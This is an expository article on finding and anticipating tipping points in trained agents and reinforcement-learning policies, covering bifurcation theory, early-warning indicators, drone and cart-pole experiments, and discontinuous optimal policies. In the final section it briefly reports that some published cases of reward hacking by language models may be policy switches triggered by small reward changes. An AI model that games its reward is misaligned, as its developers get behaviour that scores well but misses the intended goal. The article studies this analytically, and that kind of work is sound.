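# Detecting tipping points in the behavior of trained agents

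## Tipping points, bifurcations and slow recovery

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, gave an agent running on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 a simulated puzzle about moving objects between rooms. The agent succeeded every time with a total of 5 rooms, containers and items to track, but never with 20 or more. In a finer scan, the change occurred near 14.

A value like that 14 is a tipping point, meaning that a small further change in one condition near that value produces a large change in what the agent does. Tipping points matter to anyone who tests an agent under some conditions and uses it under others, because steady results on one side of a tipping point are weak evidence about behavior on the other. Ecologists and climate scientists have a similar problem with fisheries, grasslands and ocean currents, and they have taken two tools for it from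 the mathematics of dynamical systems. Bifurcation analysis works out where a system's stable states appear and vanish. Early-warning indicators are statistics meant to reveal a tipping point before the system crosses it. Most of them rely on the fact that some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they near the threshold. How well either tool applies to trained agents depends on what kind of change the agent undergoes and what one treats as the system.

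An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses an action from what it has observed. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that scores the results. A training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total reward over an episode, called the return. A language model can also serve as a policy if a program gives it observations as text and carries out the actions it writes. Song and Cai used a language model in this way and left the model itself unchanged throughout.

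The control parameter is the condition an experimenter varies, such as the number of things to track, the weight on some part of the reward, or the exploration rate. The order parameter is the measured quantity whose change marks the new behavior. In the puzzle, it was the success rate over 100 attempts at each setting of the main grid. Both terms come from the physics of phase transitions. Physicists use "phase transition" for a singular change in a very large system, but machine-learning papers often use it for any abrupt change. Song and Cai say they use it in the looser sense, to mean a steep drop in success between neighboring points on a test grid.

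### The fold bifurcation

A state of a system is stable if the system returns to it after a small push. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's long-run states as a control parameter varies. The standard model of a sudden jump is the fold bifurcation, also known as the saddle-node, and one short equation captures it:

dx/dt = m − x²

Here x is the state of the system and m is the control parameter. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) uses the same equation, with a different letter for m, as the "normal form" of the fold, meaning that a system close to such a bifurcation reduces to this equation after a change of variables. This is why such a simple equation is widely used.

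While m is positive, x stops changing at two values, √m and −√m. The first is stable. If x is slightly above √m, x² exceeds m and x falls back, and if x is slightly below, it rises back. Any small push away from −√m grows, so −√m separates starting points that lead to √m from those where x decreases without limit. As m falls, the two values move toward each other and meet at m = 0. They vanish when m becomes negative, and x then decreases without limit, however slowly m crossed zero.

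The speed of recovery follows from a line of algebra. Write x = √m + u, where u is a small disturbance. Then du/dt = m − (√m + u)² = −2√m·u − u², and since u is small the last term hardly matters. The disturbance therefore decays at the rate

k = 2√m

and shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 in every 1/k units of time. As m approaches zero, so does k. This is critical slowing down. Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, explain it with the familiar picture of a ball in a valley: the valley floor flattens as the threshold approaches, so the ball takes longer to roll back, and the same knock carries it further.

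Often nobody can push the system and time its return. But small random disturbances push it constantly, and the slowing leaves a mark on the fluctuations. Suppose the noise has size s. Near the stable state, noise adds to the variance of x at the rate s², and recovery removes it at the rate 2k times the variance. The two balance when

variance = s²/(2k)

The other common indicator is the autocorrelation at lag 1, the correlation between the state now and the state one time unit later. It equals exp(−k), because that is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after one time unit. *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011) derives the variance formula in this setting. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) applies both formulas to ocean data.

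| m | Stable state √m | Recovery rate k | Variance | Autocorrelation at lag 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 s² | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 s² | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.25 s² | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.5 s² | 0.82 |

As m falls from 1 to 0.01, the recovery rate drops from 2 to 0.2, the variance rises tenfold and the autocorrelation rises from 0.14 to 0.82. Much of the rise comes late. At m = 0.25, three quarters of the way to the threshold, the variance has only doubled, which is easy to miss in a short or messy record.

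The formulas also require that speeds be well separated and that noise be small. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) states the first condition: the noise must vary much faster than the system recovers, and the system must recover much faster than the control parameter moves. The second part of this condition eventually fails near a fold, because recovery slows without limit. The noise must also be small compared with the gap between the stable state and the border. At m = 0.01 the gap is 0.2. With s = 0.1 the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.16, so random fluctuations could carry x over the border while m is still positive, which is called noise-induced tipping. A control parameter that moves too fast can also cause a jump, which is called rate-induced tipping.

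### Where the indicators come from

The idea that one piece of mathematics might describe sudden change in every field is older than the indicators. René Thom's catastrophe theory became popular in the 1970s, and people applied it to biology, economics, psychology and even linguistics. In *To tip or not to tip*, Börner and Dijkstra recall that it then lost credibility, largely because its users applied it loosely and could not test it well against data. They worry that talk of tipping points could lose credibility too.

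Modern research on early-warning signals took shape in ecology and climate science. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviewed this work. It argued that models of complex systems are rarely accurate enough to predict where a threshold lies, but that systems near a threshold behave alike in some ways whatever their details. Slowing down must occur in any continuous model that approaches a fold, and in the models they reviewed it typically began far from the threshold. Slower recovery from a push, higher autocorrelation and higher variance are therefore possible warning signals. In their simulation of a harvested population, the standard deviation of the fluctuations rose from 0.016 far from the threshold to 0.091 close to it, and the correlation between successive states rose from 0.76 to 0.90.

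Most of the evidence at that point came from simple models, with some from controlled experiments on lasers and neurons. A follow-up review, *Anticipating critical transitions* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012), found a mixed record across the sciences. It described slowing down as a "broad spectrum" indicator that does not occur before every abrupt shift and is not specific to tipping points.

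Slow recovery from a disturbance may be the most useful of the three signals for trained agents, though it is the one ecologists can measure least often. Scheffer and colleagues thought direct tests of recovery impractical for most natural systems, since nobody can disturb a lake over and over. Such tests are much easier with an agent in a simulator, because an experimenter can restore it to the same state, disturb it, and repeat this a thousand times.

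A push reveals slow recovery only if it disturbs a variable whose recovery slows near the tipping point. *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System* (Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues, 2024) measured slow recovery in a laser near its threshold, the pump power at which it begins to emit light. Earlier attempts had failed because they disturbed the pump power. With the laser off, that affects only the population of excited atoms, which recovers at the same rate at any distance from the threshold. When the team briefly changed the light losses inside the laser instead, the response lasted longer closer to the threshold. The length of the push also mattered. Pushes of 1 microsecond marked the threshold well but gave no advance warning while the laser was off. Pushes of 2.5 microseconds did give warning, but the slowest response came slightly too early, at 98 percent of the threshold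 power.

### Hysteresis

In the equation m − x² the state has nowhere to land after the fold. Most systems of interest do land somewhere, and then getting back is a separate problem. Kéfi and colleagues use a classic model of grazing, in which vegetation biomass V changes at the rate

dV/dt = V(1 − V/K) − cV²/(V² + 1)

where K is the most vegetation the land can carry and c is the maximum grazing rate. Set K to 10 and raise c slowly. The vegetation thins a little at a time until c reaches about 2.60 (the figures come from solving the equation), where the green state meets an unstable state and disappears. Biomass then collapses from about 4.8 to about 0.4. Bringing c back to 2.5 does nothing, because the bare state is stable there too. The vegetation returns only when c drops below about 1.79, where the bare state meets an unstable state in its turn. Between 1.79 and 2.60 the land can be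 green or bare, and which it is depends on its past.

This dependence on history is called hysteresis. In an agent, it would mean that a bad behavior brought on by a change in reward or workload persists after the change is reversed. The test is to raise the control parameter and then lower it while the same system keeps running, and check whether the behavior jumps at the same value in both directions. The sweep has to be slow. Börner and Dijkstra point out that even a linear system, which cannot tip, follows different paths up and down if it has inertia and the parameter changes faster than the system can respond.

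### Bifurcation, optimum switch and crossover

At least three kinds of process can produce a steep drop on a graph of the order parameter, and they differ in whether recovery should slow down before the drop.

At a bifurcation, such as a fold, a long-run state appears, vanishes or changes its stability. Kéfi and colleagues also simulated the Hopf bifurcation, where a steady state gives way to regular oscillation, and the transcritical bifurcation, where two states meet and exchange stability. Variance and autocorrelation peaked at both, much as they do at a fold. Slow recovery is therefore expected before local bifurcations like these. It is less certain when an oscillating or chaotic state meets the boundary of its basin, because this can happen without any steady state losing stability.

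A crossover is a smooth but steep change in which stability is never lost. *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) gives a model in which the same rule can produce both crossovers and folds. In the model, q is the probability of one of two responses, and its next value is σ(β(αq − κ)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity αq − κ acts as the advantage of that response, which grows as the response becomes more common and falls as a cost κ rises. The parameter β sets how sharply the choice depends on this advantage. The rule is algebraically the same as the softmax formula that many reinforcement-learning algorithms use to turn values into action probabilities.

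If βα is 4 or less, q has exactly one equilibrium value for each value of the cost κ, and it changes continuously as κ rises. If βα is greater than 4, there is a range of costs over which q has two stable values, with a fold at each end of the range and hysteresis in between. For example, at βα = 8, q drops from its high value once κ/α rises above about 0.63, and returns to it only when κ/α falls below about 0.37.

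At βα = 3.6, q changes smoothly with κ/α, but the change can still be steep. When κ/α is 0.5, q rests at 0.50, and raising κ/α by just 0.01 lowers it to about 0.42. On a coarse test grid, this would look like a sudden jump. At the steepest point, a disturbance keeps 90 percent of its size from one step to the next, so with a little noise the autocorrelation would climb to 0.9 even though the system never tips. In the grazing model with K = 2, where vegetation also declines smoothly, Kéfi and colleagues found that variance and autocorrelation still rose, but less steeply than before a bifurcation. A smooth crossover therefore produces a weaker version of the warning signal, which in practice is hard to distinguish from the early rise before a bifurcation. This is a serious weakness if the signal is meant to predict which of the two is coming.

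At an optimum switch, a different solution becomes the best one while the old solution remains stable. For example, a delivery agent might choose between a safe road worth 1 point and a short road worth 2 points if it is open and nothing if it is closed. The short road is better when the chance that it is open exceeds one half. A planner that always picks the better road changes its route abruptly at one half, although the expected value of each road changes smoothly. Neither route becomes unstable, so no valley flattens and there is no reason to expect slow recovery.

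Learning can also produce a switch of this kind. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an idealized learner that weighs a policy's regret, its shortfall from the best attainable return, against a measure of the policy's complexity. Suppose a simple policy has δG more regret than a complex one, and the complex one has δλ more complexity. The learner favors the simple policy until the sample size reaches n*, where n*/log n* = δλ/δG, and favors the complex one beyond that. Both policies are local minima of the regret before and after the switch, so the formula gives no reason to expect slower recovery around either.

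A real training run may not switch solutions as soon as the ideal learner does. It may stay in the old solution well past n* until noise dislodges it, and some runs will leave earlier than others. The variance between runs then grows even though no single run has become slower to recover. Someone who tracked only the variance could mistake this for critical slowing down.

### Locating and anticipating

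Locating a tipping point uses data from both sides of it, whereas anticipating one uses only data from before it. Song and Cai located a tipping point at 14. They define the critical point as a tested value at which success is low, directly after a value at which it was high, so it cannot be identified until the agent has failed. This is often good enough for a fixed agent in a simulator, where failures do little harm. Anticipation is worthwhile when data from beyond the tipping point would be expensive or dangerous to collect, or is not yet available, as with a model that nobody has trained yet or the remaining weeks of a long training run.

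Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) tried to anticipate the collapse of a large Atlantic current system. They used sea-surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 as a proxy for the system's strength, fitted a noisy fold to them, and extrapolated to a collapse between 2037 and 2109, with 95 percent confidence. Because the data contain no collapse, these dates depend on the assumptions that the system is approaching a fold and that the unseen control parameter is moving toward it at a constant rate. Such a forecast also needs a long record. With a 50-year window and a control parameter that starts near −2.7 and tips at 0, they could detect the rise in variance only from about −1.2 onward, more than halfway to the tipping point. Detecting the rise in autocorrelation at the same point required a window of about 75 years.

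Change points and indicator peaks are both commonly misread. Börner and Dijkstra note that a change point in a time series does not in general mark the critical threshold, because a system can respond late, or tip without having crossed any threshold in the control parameter. An indicator can warn of a threshold only by rising before it, and the peak may come too late. When Marconi and colleagues swept their laser's pump power upward, the response time peaked after the threshold, and later for faster sweeps. Theory put the peak 1.6 percent beyond the threshold at the slowest of three speeds and 6.4 percent beyond at the fastest, and the measurements partly agreed.

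### Three systems in one agent

So far, "the system" has been a single thing whose state changes over time. With a trained agent, three things could be the system, and variance and autocorrelation mean something different for each.

The most familiar case is a fixed policy acting in its environment. Its state is the condition of the environment plus any memory the agent carries, and time is counted in actions. For a controller that keeps a pole upright, the formulas have their textbook meaning. The pole's angle fluctuates around a steady value, its variance measures how far disturbances move it, its autocorrelation measures how long they last, and one can push the pole and time its return. These measures are harder to apply to tasks that end. Song and Cai's attempts lasted at most 40 steps, which may be too few for the state to settle. Results from separate attempts cannot replace a time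 series either. If every attempt starts afresh, the autocorrelation between them is zero at any workload, and hysteresis cannot occur. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it rises from 0 to 0.25 as success falls from 100 to 50 percent, whatever causes the fall. The sharp drop in success near 14 is well measured, but success rates alone cannot show whether a bifurcation causes it.

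The learning process is also a system, whose state is the set of the network's weights and whose time is measured in training updates. Elliott and colleagues describe learning in these terms, as long plateaus separated by quick drops in regret. This system still needs a control parameter, such as a reward weight or exploration rate that someone changes slowly, or the amount of data seen so far. If only the number of updates changes, a jump may just mean that training has slowly left a nearly flat region, without a bifurcation.

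Variance during learning measures how much random batches of experience make the weights or the return fluctuate, and autocorrelation measures how much of a deviation persists from one update to the next. Both depend on the training settings. If each update removes a fifth of any deviation, the autocorrelation is 0.8. Halving the learning rate means each update removes only a tenth, so the autocorrelation rises to 0.9 and the variance falls by about half, even though the landscape on which the agent learns has not changed. In reinforcement learning, the size of the noise can also drift simply because a changed policy collects different experience. The choice of measurement matters too, because a network has many weights. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's 2026 analysis shows that a measurement that mostly picks up stable directions can hide the slowing in the critical direction until very close to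 the fold. The average return may well be such a measurement.

The remaining candidate is the map from training conditions to the finished policy. Elliott and colleagues, for example, trained agents with different discount rates (how much less a later reward counts) and different shares of episodes in which the goal sat at a random place. Each point on such a map is a separate training run, so variance is now the spread between runs that differ only in their random seed. It will grow near any boundary where some runs fall on one side and some on the other, even if the boundary is a harmless crossover. Autocorrelation is meaningless here because the agent trained at one setting is not a later state of the agent trained at the previous setting. For the same reason, a map of runs that all start from scratch cannot show hysteresis. To test for it, an experimenter would have to keep training one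 agent while moving the settings up and then back down in order. The only way to get a time series is to watch the learning at each setting and measure how long it takes to settle after a disturbance, but this measures the learning process.

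## A trained controller as its environment changes

Engineers often freeze a policy before they deploy it. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) gives safety and certification as reasons, since changing the network could alter behavior that has already been checked. But a frozen policy can fail badly when its environment changes. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two agents trained on the video game Breakout scored 351 and 303 when the game always carried out their chosen actions. When it instead repeated their previous action with probability 0.25, both scored about 26. Two settings are too few to tell whether the scores fell gradually or at a tipping point in between.

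### A loop that can be solved exactly

Suppose x measures how far a system has strayed from its target, and changes by the rule

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + noise

where u is the agent's action. If a is greater than 1, deviations grow unless the agent acts. Suppose training produced the policy u = −0.5x and then ended. Substituting this gives

x(t+1) = (a − 0.5)·x(t) + noise

The multiplier a − 0.5 is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after one step, so it is also the autocorrelation at lag 1. Noise and recovery balance as before, so the variance of x is the noise variance divided by 1 − (a − 0.5)². The environment now drifts, slowly raising a.

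| a | Multiplier and autocorrelation | Variance per unit of noise variance | Steps to halve a disturbance | Border if the action cannot exceed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.70 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| 1.3 | 0.80 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 1.4 | 0.90 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| 1.45 | 0.95 | 10.3 | 13.5 | 2.2 |

The multiplier reaches 1 at a = 1.5, and disturbances stop fading. The average of x stays at zero until then, so someone watching only the average would see nothing wrong.

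Just beyond 1.5, this failure is slow. At a = 1.51, a deviation takes about 70 steps to double, because the agent still pushes back harder the further it strays. But real motors have a maximum force. If u must stay between −1 and 1, the policy hits its limit when x is 2 away from the target, and beyond that the agent can only subtract 1 per step. It can still return from any distance below 1/(a − 1), which is the border in the last column. Outside the border there is a runaway, in which each step multiplies the agent's distance from the border by a. At a = 1.51, that distance doubles in less than two steps. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that cannot be reset, includes a similar trap, a region that pulls inward with more force than the agent can exert.

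As a rises, the border moves closer to the target and the agent's fluctuations grow. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the border is about 12 standard deviations of these fluctuations from the target at a = 1.2, but only 2.3 at a = 1.45. At that point, noise would probably push the agent across the border within a few hundred steps, even though the target state is still stable. Reversing the drift in a may not bring the agent back, because of hysteresis. An agent that has reached x = 10 returns only if a drops below 1.1. With a smoother limit, such as u = −tanh(0.5x), the borders on either side move toward the target and meet it at a = 1.5 in a subcritical pitchfork bifurcation.

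The autocorrelation approaches 1 in this example because the agent corrects too little. A controller that corrects too much, or too late, can instead lose stability through a growing oscillation. The autocorrelation then approaches the cosine of the angle the oscillation covers between measurements. This cosine is close to 1 only if each cycle contains many measurements.

### Cart-poles and damaged drones

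The closest physical tests of this idea come from a group at Delft University of Technology, which used hand-designed controllers. In *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated a cart that balances a pole and increased the torque tipping the pole over, with 100 runs at each setting. When they doubled the torque, the median autocorrelation of the motor force rose from 0.74 to 0.79, while the average tilt error hardly changed. At 2.5 times the normal torque, the autocorrelation was 0.83 and the error had roughly quadrupled. At 3 times, the pole fell in 98 percent of runs. The useful signal was the rise in autocorrelation above its normal level, since an alarm set close to the theoretical value of 1 would have given no warning.

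For *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues cut the tips off an autonomous drone's propellers. The drone consistently lost control near 30 percent damage, and occasionally did so at 15 percent in demanding flight. In 247 flights at 0, 10 and 15 percent damage, the autocorrelation of the rotor speeds rose with the damage, but the distributions overlapped. A randomly chosen value from a damaged drone exceeded one from an undamaged drone 59 percent of the time at 10 percent damage and 76 percent of the time at 15 percent. The team notes that the indicator requires a healthy drone for comparison and does not measure the distance to the threshold. The indicator also depends on what the drone is doing. In later flights by van Beers and colleagues, the autocorrelation for a drone that had lost about 14.5 percent of one rotor's thrust was normal during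 hovering and rose only during figure-eights.

The group has also forecast individual failures. In *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, Van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (2026) used recordings from four drones that included 91 losses of control. Their method runs several detectors on the autocorrelation, each with a different time window. Detectors with shorter windows react first, and the delay before the next one reacts helps to estimate the time left. The method forecast losses of control up to 0.9 seconds ahead. On one drone, it caught all 34 losses but also raised an alarm in 2 of 11 normal flights. It did almost as well when the team replaced the data on what failure looks like with an assumption that the autocorrelation would lie between 0.9 and 1. The method does anticipate failures, but the team still had to know roughly how fast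 they develop in order to choose the time windows.

Detecting that the environment has changed is a different task from detecting a tipping point. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) detects shifts in the environment's transition probabilities by comparing the paths a fixed policy takes. In the linear loop, a drop in *a* from 1.2 to 0.9 would also be a shift, but it would make the agent safer.

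### Stability in trained networks

Nobody can simply write down the multiplier for a neural policy in a complicated environment. One substitute is the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two nearby trajectories separate. In the linear loop it is the logarithm of the multiplier, so it rises from −0.36 at a = 1.2 to −0.05 at a = 1.45 and reaches zero at the tipping point. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports this exponent for simulated bodies under three kinds of trained policy. It was positive for all three in the standing, walking and running tasks with the more complex bodies, so the motion was chaotic. Agents like these may have no steady state to return to more slowly as a tipping point approaches.

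Redman (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*, approximates the agent and its environment by a linear system with more variables. The mathematical basis is the Koopman operator: even if a state changes by a nonlinear rule, functions of that state change by a linear one, provided that one includes enough functions. Redman recorded the states and actions of each trained agent in 100 new trials, then "lifted" the data by combining each state with several earlier ones into a longer list, z. A standard fitting algorithm found the matrices A and B that best satisfy

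z(t+1) = A·z(t) + B·u(t)

Two numbers summarize the result. The largest absolute eigenvalue of A measures stability. Patterns in the fitted model fade if it is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. The rank of the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …], divided by its maximum possible value, measures controllability, which is the share of independent directions in which actions can move z.

Redman applied this to three standard tasks, which were balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum called Acrobot, and landing a spacecraft. For each task, 25 agents were trained with each of two algorithms, PPO and A2C. The better-performing agents generally had higher controllability. The eigenvalue is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on the task. A smaller eigenvalue accompanied better performance on both the lander and Acrobot. Redman reads it as greater stability on the lander, which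 helps a landing, but as less stable, more transient motion on Acrobot, which helps to fling the pendulum upward.

The pole-balancing agents trained with A2C had nearly flat reward for the first 1,000 epochs of training, but late in that period the eigenvalue fell and controllability rose. Redman suspected hidden progress and trained them for another 1,000 epochs. The reward began to climb, and was much higher by epoch 1,600. These shifts did anticipate a change, but it was an improvement during training in a fixed environment. The results are also averages over 25 agents measured every 200 epochs, so they cannot show whether any single agent changed abruptly.

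The method would need one change to monitor a frozen policy. The matrix A describes the dynamics apart from the agent's actions, but the safety of the loop depends on both together. In the linear loop, the action is always exactly −0.5x, so A = 1.2 with B = 1 fits the data exactly as well as A = 0.7 with B = 0. Some randomness in the actions would distinguish these fits, but for a drift warning it would be simpler to fit z(t+1) = M·z(t) without the actions and track the largest eigenvalue of M. Redman also assumes that competent agents are not chaotic. This may be reasonable for these three tasks, but it conflicts with the Lyapunov exponents measured for walking and running.

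### Transitions inside the agent and between agents

Aguilera and Bedia (2017) changed the controller instead of the environment in *Adaptation to criticality through organizational invariance in embodied agents*. Their agents were small networks of on-off units that switched randomly, built like the Ising model that physicists use for magnets. Without using any reward, a learning rule adjusted the connections until the correlations between units resembled those in an Ising model at its critical temperature, the point between order and disorder. Ten agents drove a weak car that had to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and ten others controlled an Acrobot.

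After training, Aguilera and Bedia multiplied all of an agent's biases and connection strengths by a number β, and tried 101 values from 0.1 to 10. A low β makes the units behave more randomly and a high β makes them more rigid. At each value they estimated the entropy H, which measures how varied the network's activity is, and from its slope the heat capacity

C = −β·dH/dβ

The heat capacity peaked near β = 1, and the peak grew with the number of hidden units. Physicists expect such growth at a phase transition, although these networks had at most 64 hidden units. Behavior changed in the same region. In the example shown, the car could not reach the top at β = 0.75, reached it in varied ways at β = 1, and swung rigidly from peak to peak at β = 1.2.

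In an isolated network of this type, heat capacity equals β² times the variance of the network's energy, so the rise in heat capacity before its peak is closely related to the rising variance that researchers use elsewhere to warn of tipping points. Aguilera and Bedia located the transition but did not test whether this rise could warn of it.

When agents learn together, each agent's environment changes as the others learn. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2026) treats the parameters of all the agents as one noisy system and studies the long-run pattern, or attractor, it settles into. The paper examines how widely the parameters keep varying, the largest Lyapunov exponent, and plots that mark when the system returns to an earlier state. It also estimates the attractor's dimension, which is about 0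 for a fixed point and 1 for a cycle. A fractional dimension above 1 suggests chaos.

The labels Rudd-Jones and colleagues give their results depend on judgment as well as on the numbers. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the parameters varied widely (a spread of 2.35), the exponent was 0.039 and the dimension was 1.15. They interpret this as cycling, although they also list a positive exponent as evidence of chaos. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the spread was only 0.10, the exponent was near zero and the dimension was 0.44, which they call a fixed point. A cooperative task with three agents had the same dimension, but they interpret the result as a noisy cycle, partly because the spread was 0.96.

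Rudd-Jones and colleagues then varied two training settings in Matching Pennies. Cycling faded as the discount factor approached 1. The agents settled at a fixed point when no exploration was left at the end of training, but cycled when a little remained. These sweeps show which behavior occurs at which settings, but they say the sweeps offer no formal predictive guarantees. For some simpler learning rules, the boundaries between these behaviors can be calculated exactly.

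### Disturbing the agent and timing its recovery

A simulator allows a more direct test of a frozen policy. An experimenter can hold the drifting condition at one value, let the agent settle, and save the full state, including the agent's memory and the random-number generator. They then start two copies from that state, give one a small push, and record how quickly the gap between them closes. Both copies receive the same noise, so in the linear loop it cancels, and the gap is multiplied by exactly a − 0.5 at each step. A single push is therefore enough to measure this multiplier, whereas an estimate from the autocorrelation over 100 undisturbed steps would have a standard error of about 0.07 at a = 1.2.

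The next step is to change the condition slightly and repeat the measurement. In the linear loop, the multipliers at a = 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A straight line through them reaches 1 at exactly a = 1.5, so it predicts the tipping point before the agent has failed. Near a fold, a straight line predicts the tipping point too late. In the equation dx/dt = m − x², a line through the recovery rates at m = 1 and m = 0.5 predicts a tipping point near m = −0.7, but the real one is at 0. Near a fold, the square of the recovery rate falls linearly instead, so the forecast depends on knowing which kind of bifurcation to expect.

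Varying the size of the push is also useful. The speed of recovery can be measured with small pushes, but finding the border beyond which the agent does not recover takes large ones. With the action limited to 1 and the noise turned off, an agent at a = 1.4 returns from x = 2.4 but not from x = 2.6.

Parts of this test already exist. *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (2026) defines recovery time for robot policies as the time until the predicted action is within 1.5 standard deviations of an undisturbed run at the same phase of the task. Matching the phase is important for agents that repeat a movement. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes trained policies with memory that settle into cycles, and tests those cycles by disturbing the memory while keeping the weights fixed. Even two healthy copies of a chaotic walker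 drift apart, so one would have to compare coarser measures, such as average speed or body height over many pushes.

The robot study's definition of recovery time excludes runs that fail within half a second of the push. These failures become more common near a tipping point, and excluding them would make the agent look more stable than it is, so studies should report the share of runs that fail this way alongside the recovery time.

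In *Online Learning of Heterogeneous Locomotion Dynamics under Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), experimenters pushed a robot with a frozen walking policy three times while its arm held a fixed position. The pushes displaced the end of the arm by 0.40 to 0.54 meters, and it returned each time. The experimenters tested only one condition. Repeating the pushes with increasingly heavy loads would show whether recovery slows.

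## When the best policy switches at a threshold

A frozen controller fails when its steady state loses stability. If the agent is retrained at each new setting, its behavior can jump simply because a different policy has become the best one.

Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, give two small examples. In one, an agent on a grid receives a reward of c times its horizontal position, so it should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative. Lowering c from 3 to 2 does not change the best policy, but lowering c from 0.01 to −0.01 reverses it. In the other example, a treadmill blocks the way to a reward of 10, while a reward of 1 lies in the opposite direction. An agent faster than the treadmill should cross it, and a slower one should take the smaller reward. Ingebrand and colleagues expect most tasks to have long stretches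 where the best policy changes little or not at all, separated by a few abrupt switches.

### The Policy Cliff

In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) uses Q-values to analyze these switches in general. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q-value.

Xu assumes that the sets of states and actions are compact, which includes all finite sets, and that rewards and the probabilities of the next state vary continuously with the state and action. The discount factor γ must be below 1. Under these assumptions, changing each reward by at most ε changes each Q-value by at most ε/(1 − γ).

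The discontinuity comes from picking the largest Q-value. Suppose that in some state a finite number of actions, at least two, tie for best. Xu proves that any rule that assigns a deterministic optimal policy to every reward function is then discontinuous at this one. The proof starts from the values and works back to the rewards. Say the rule picks action 1. Raise the Q-value of action 2 by ε, leaving the other tied actions as they were. Then rearrange the Bellman equation, which links rewards to Q-values, to find the reward function that produces these new values:

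R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · (average over next states s′ of the largest Q(s′, a′))

This reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε. However small ε is, action 2 is now the only best action, so the policy has to switch. Choosing at random among tied actions does not avoid the problem. If m actions tie and the policy gives them equal probability, the same change moves a fraction (m − 1)/m of the probability, which is half for two actions and 90 percent for ten.

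This result concerns the map from rewards to optimal policies, so there is no recovery to measure. Xu's bound on the Q-values implies that if the best action's Q-value exceeds the next best by g > 0, no reward change smaller than g(1 − γ)/2 can change which action is best. For g = 1 and γ = 0.99, this margin is 0.005. It is a worst case, and most larger changes would also leave the best action the same.

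Xu also shows that entropy regularization, which adds a bonus for randomness (α times the entropy of the policy) to the reward, removes the discontinuity. When rewards change by ε, the share of probability that moves is then at most ε/(2α(1 − γ)). The jump becomes a crossover, a continuous change that can still be very steep. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 5,000ε, so it does not rule out a complete change of behavior when rewards change by 0.0002.

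### How well the theory fits real training

For a language model, Xu treats each token (a word or part of one) as an action and the text so far as the state. Both sets are finite, so the continuity assumptions hold automatically. Exact ties are unusual when rewards can take any value, but common when the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) shows that, without regularization, any distribution over the correct answers is then optimal. A small change to the reward can break the tie. For example, a slight penalty on length makes the shortest correct answer optimal. Xu also interprets some published cases of reward hacking as switches of this kind, but the size of the reward change in those cases is unknown.

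Training does not choose among tied policies arbitrarily, however. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that with right-or-wrong rewards, and under certain regularity conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the optimal policy closest to the one it started from. Developers often reinforce this with a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of the original model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that is optimal under the usual form of this penalty:

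π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

Here π₀ is the original model, y is a response and β is the weight of the penalty. Two responses with equal reward keep their original odds. If one has a reward higher by D, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by exp(D/β). Xu's experiments used β = 0.001, so an advantage of 0.001 multiplies the odds by 2.7 and an advantage of 0.01 multiplies them by about 22,000. In theory the odds change smoothly, but the change would look like a cliff to someone who varied the reward in steps of 0.01.

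The form of the penalty also affects how much probability remains on inferior strategies. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyzes a KL penalty with the two models' roles reversed, which leaves inferior strategies with at most β/D times their original share. If two strategies start out equally likely and D = 10β, the worse one can keep up to 5 percent, whereas the exponential formula leaves it about 0.005 percent. All these formulas describe the policy that maximizes the training objective, and a short run may stop well before reaching it.

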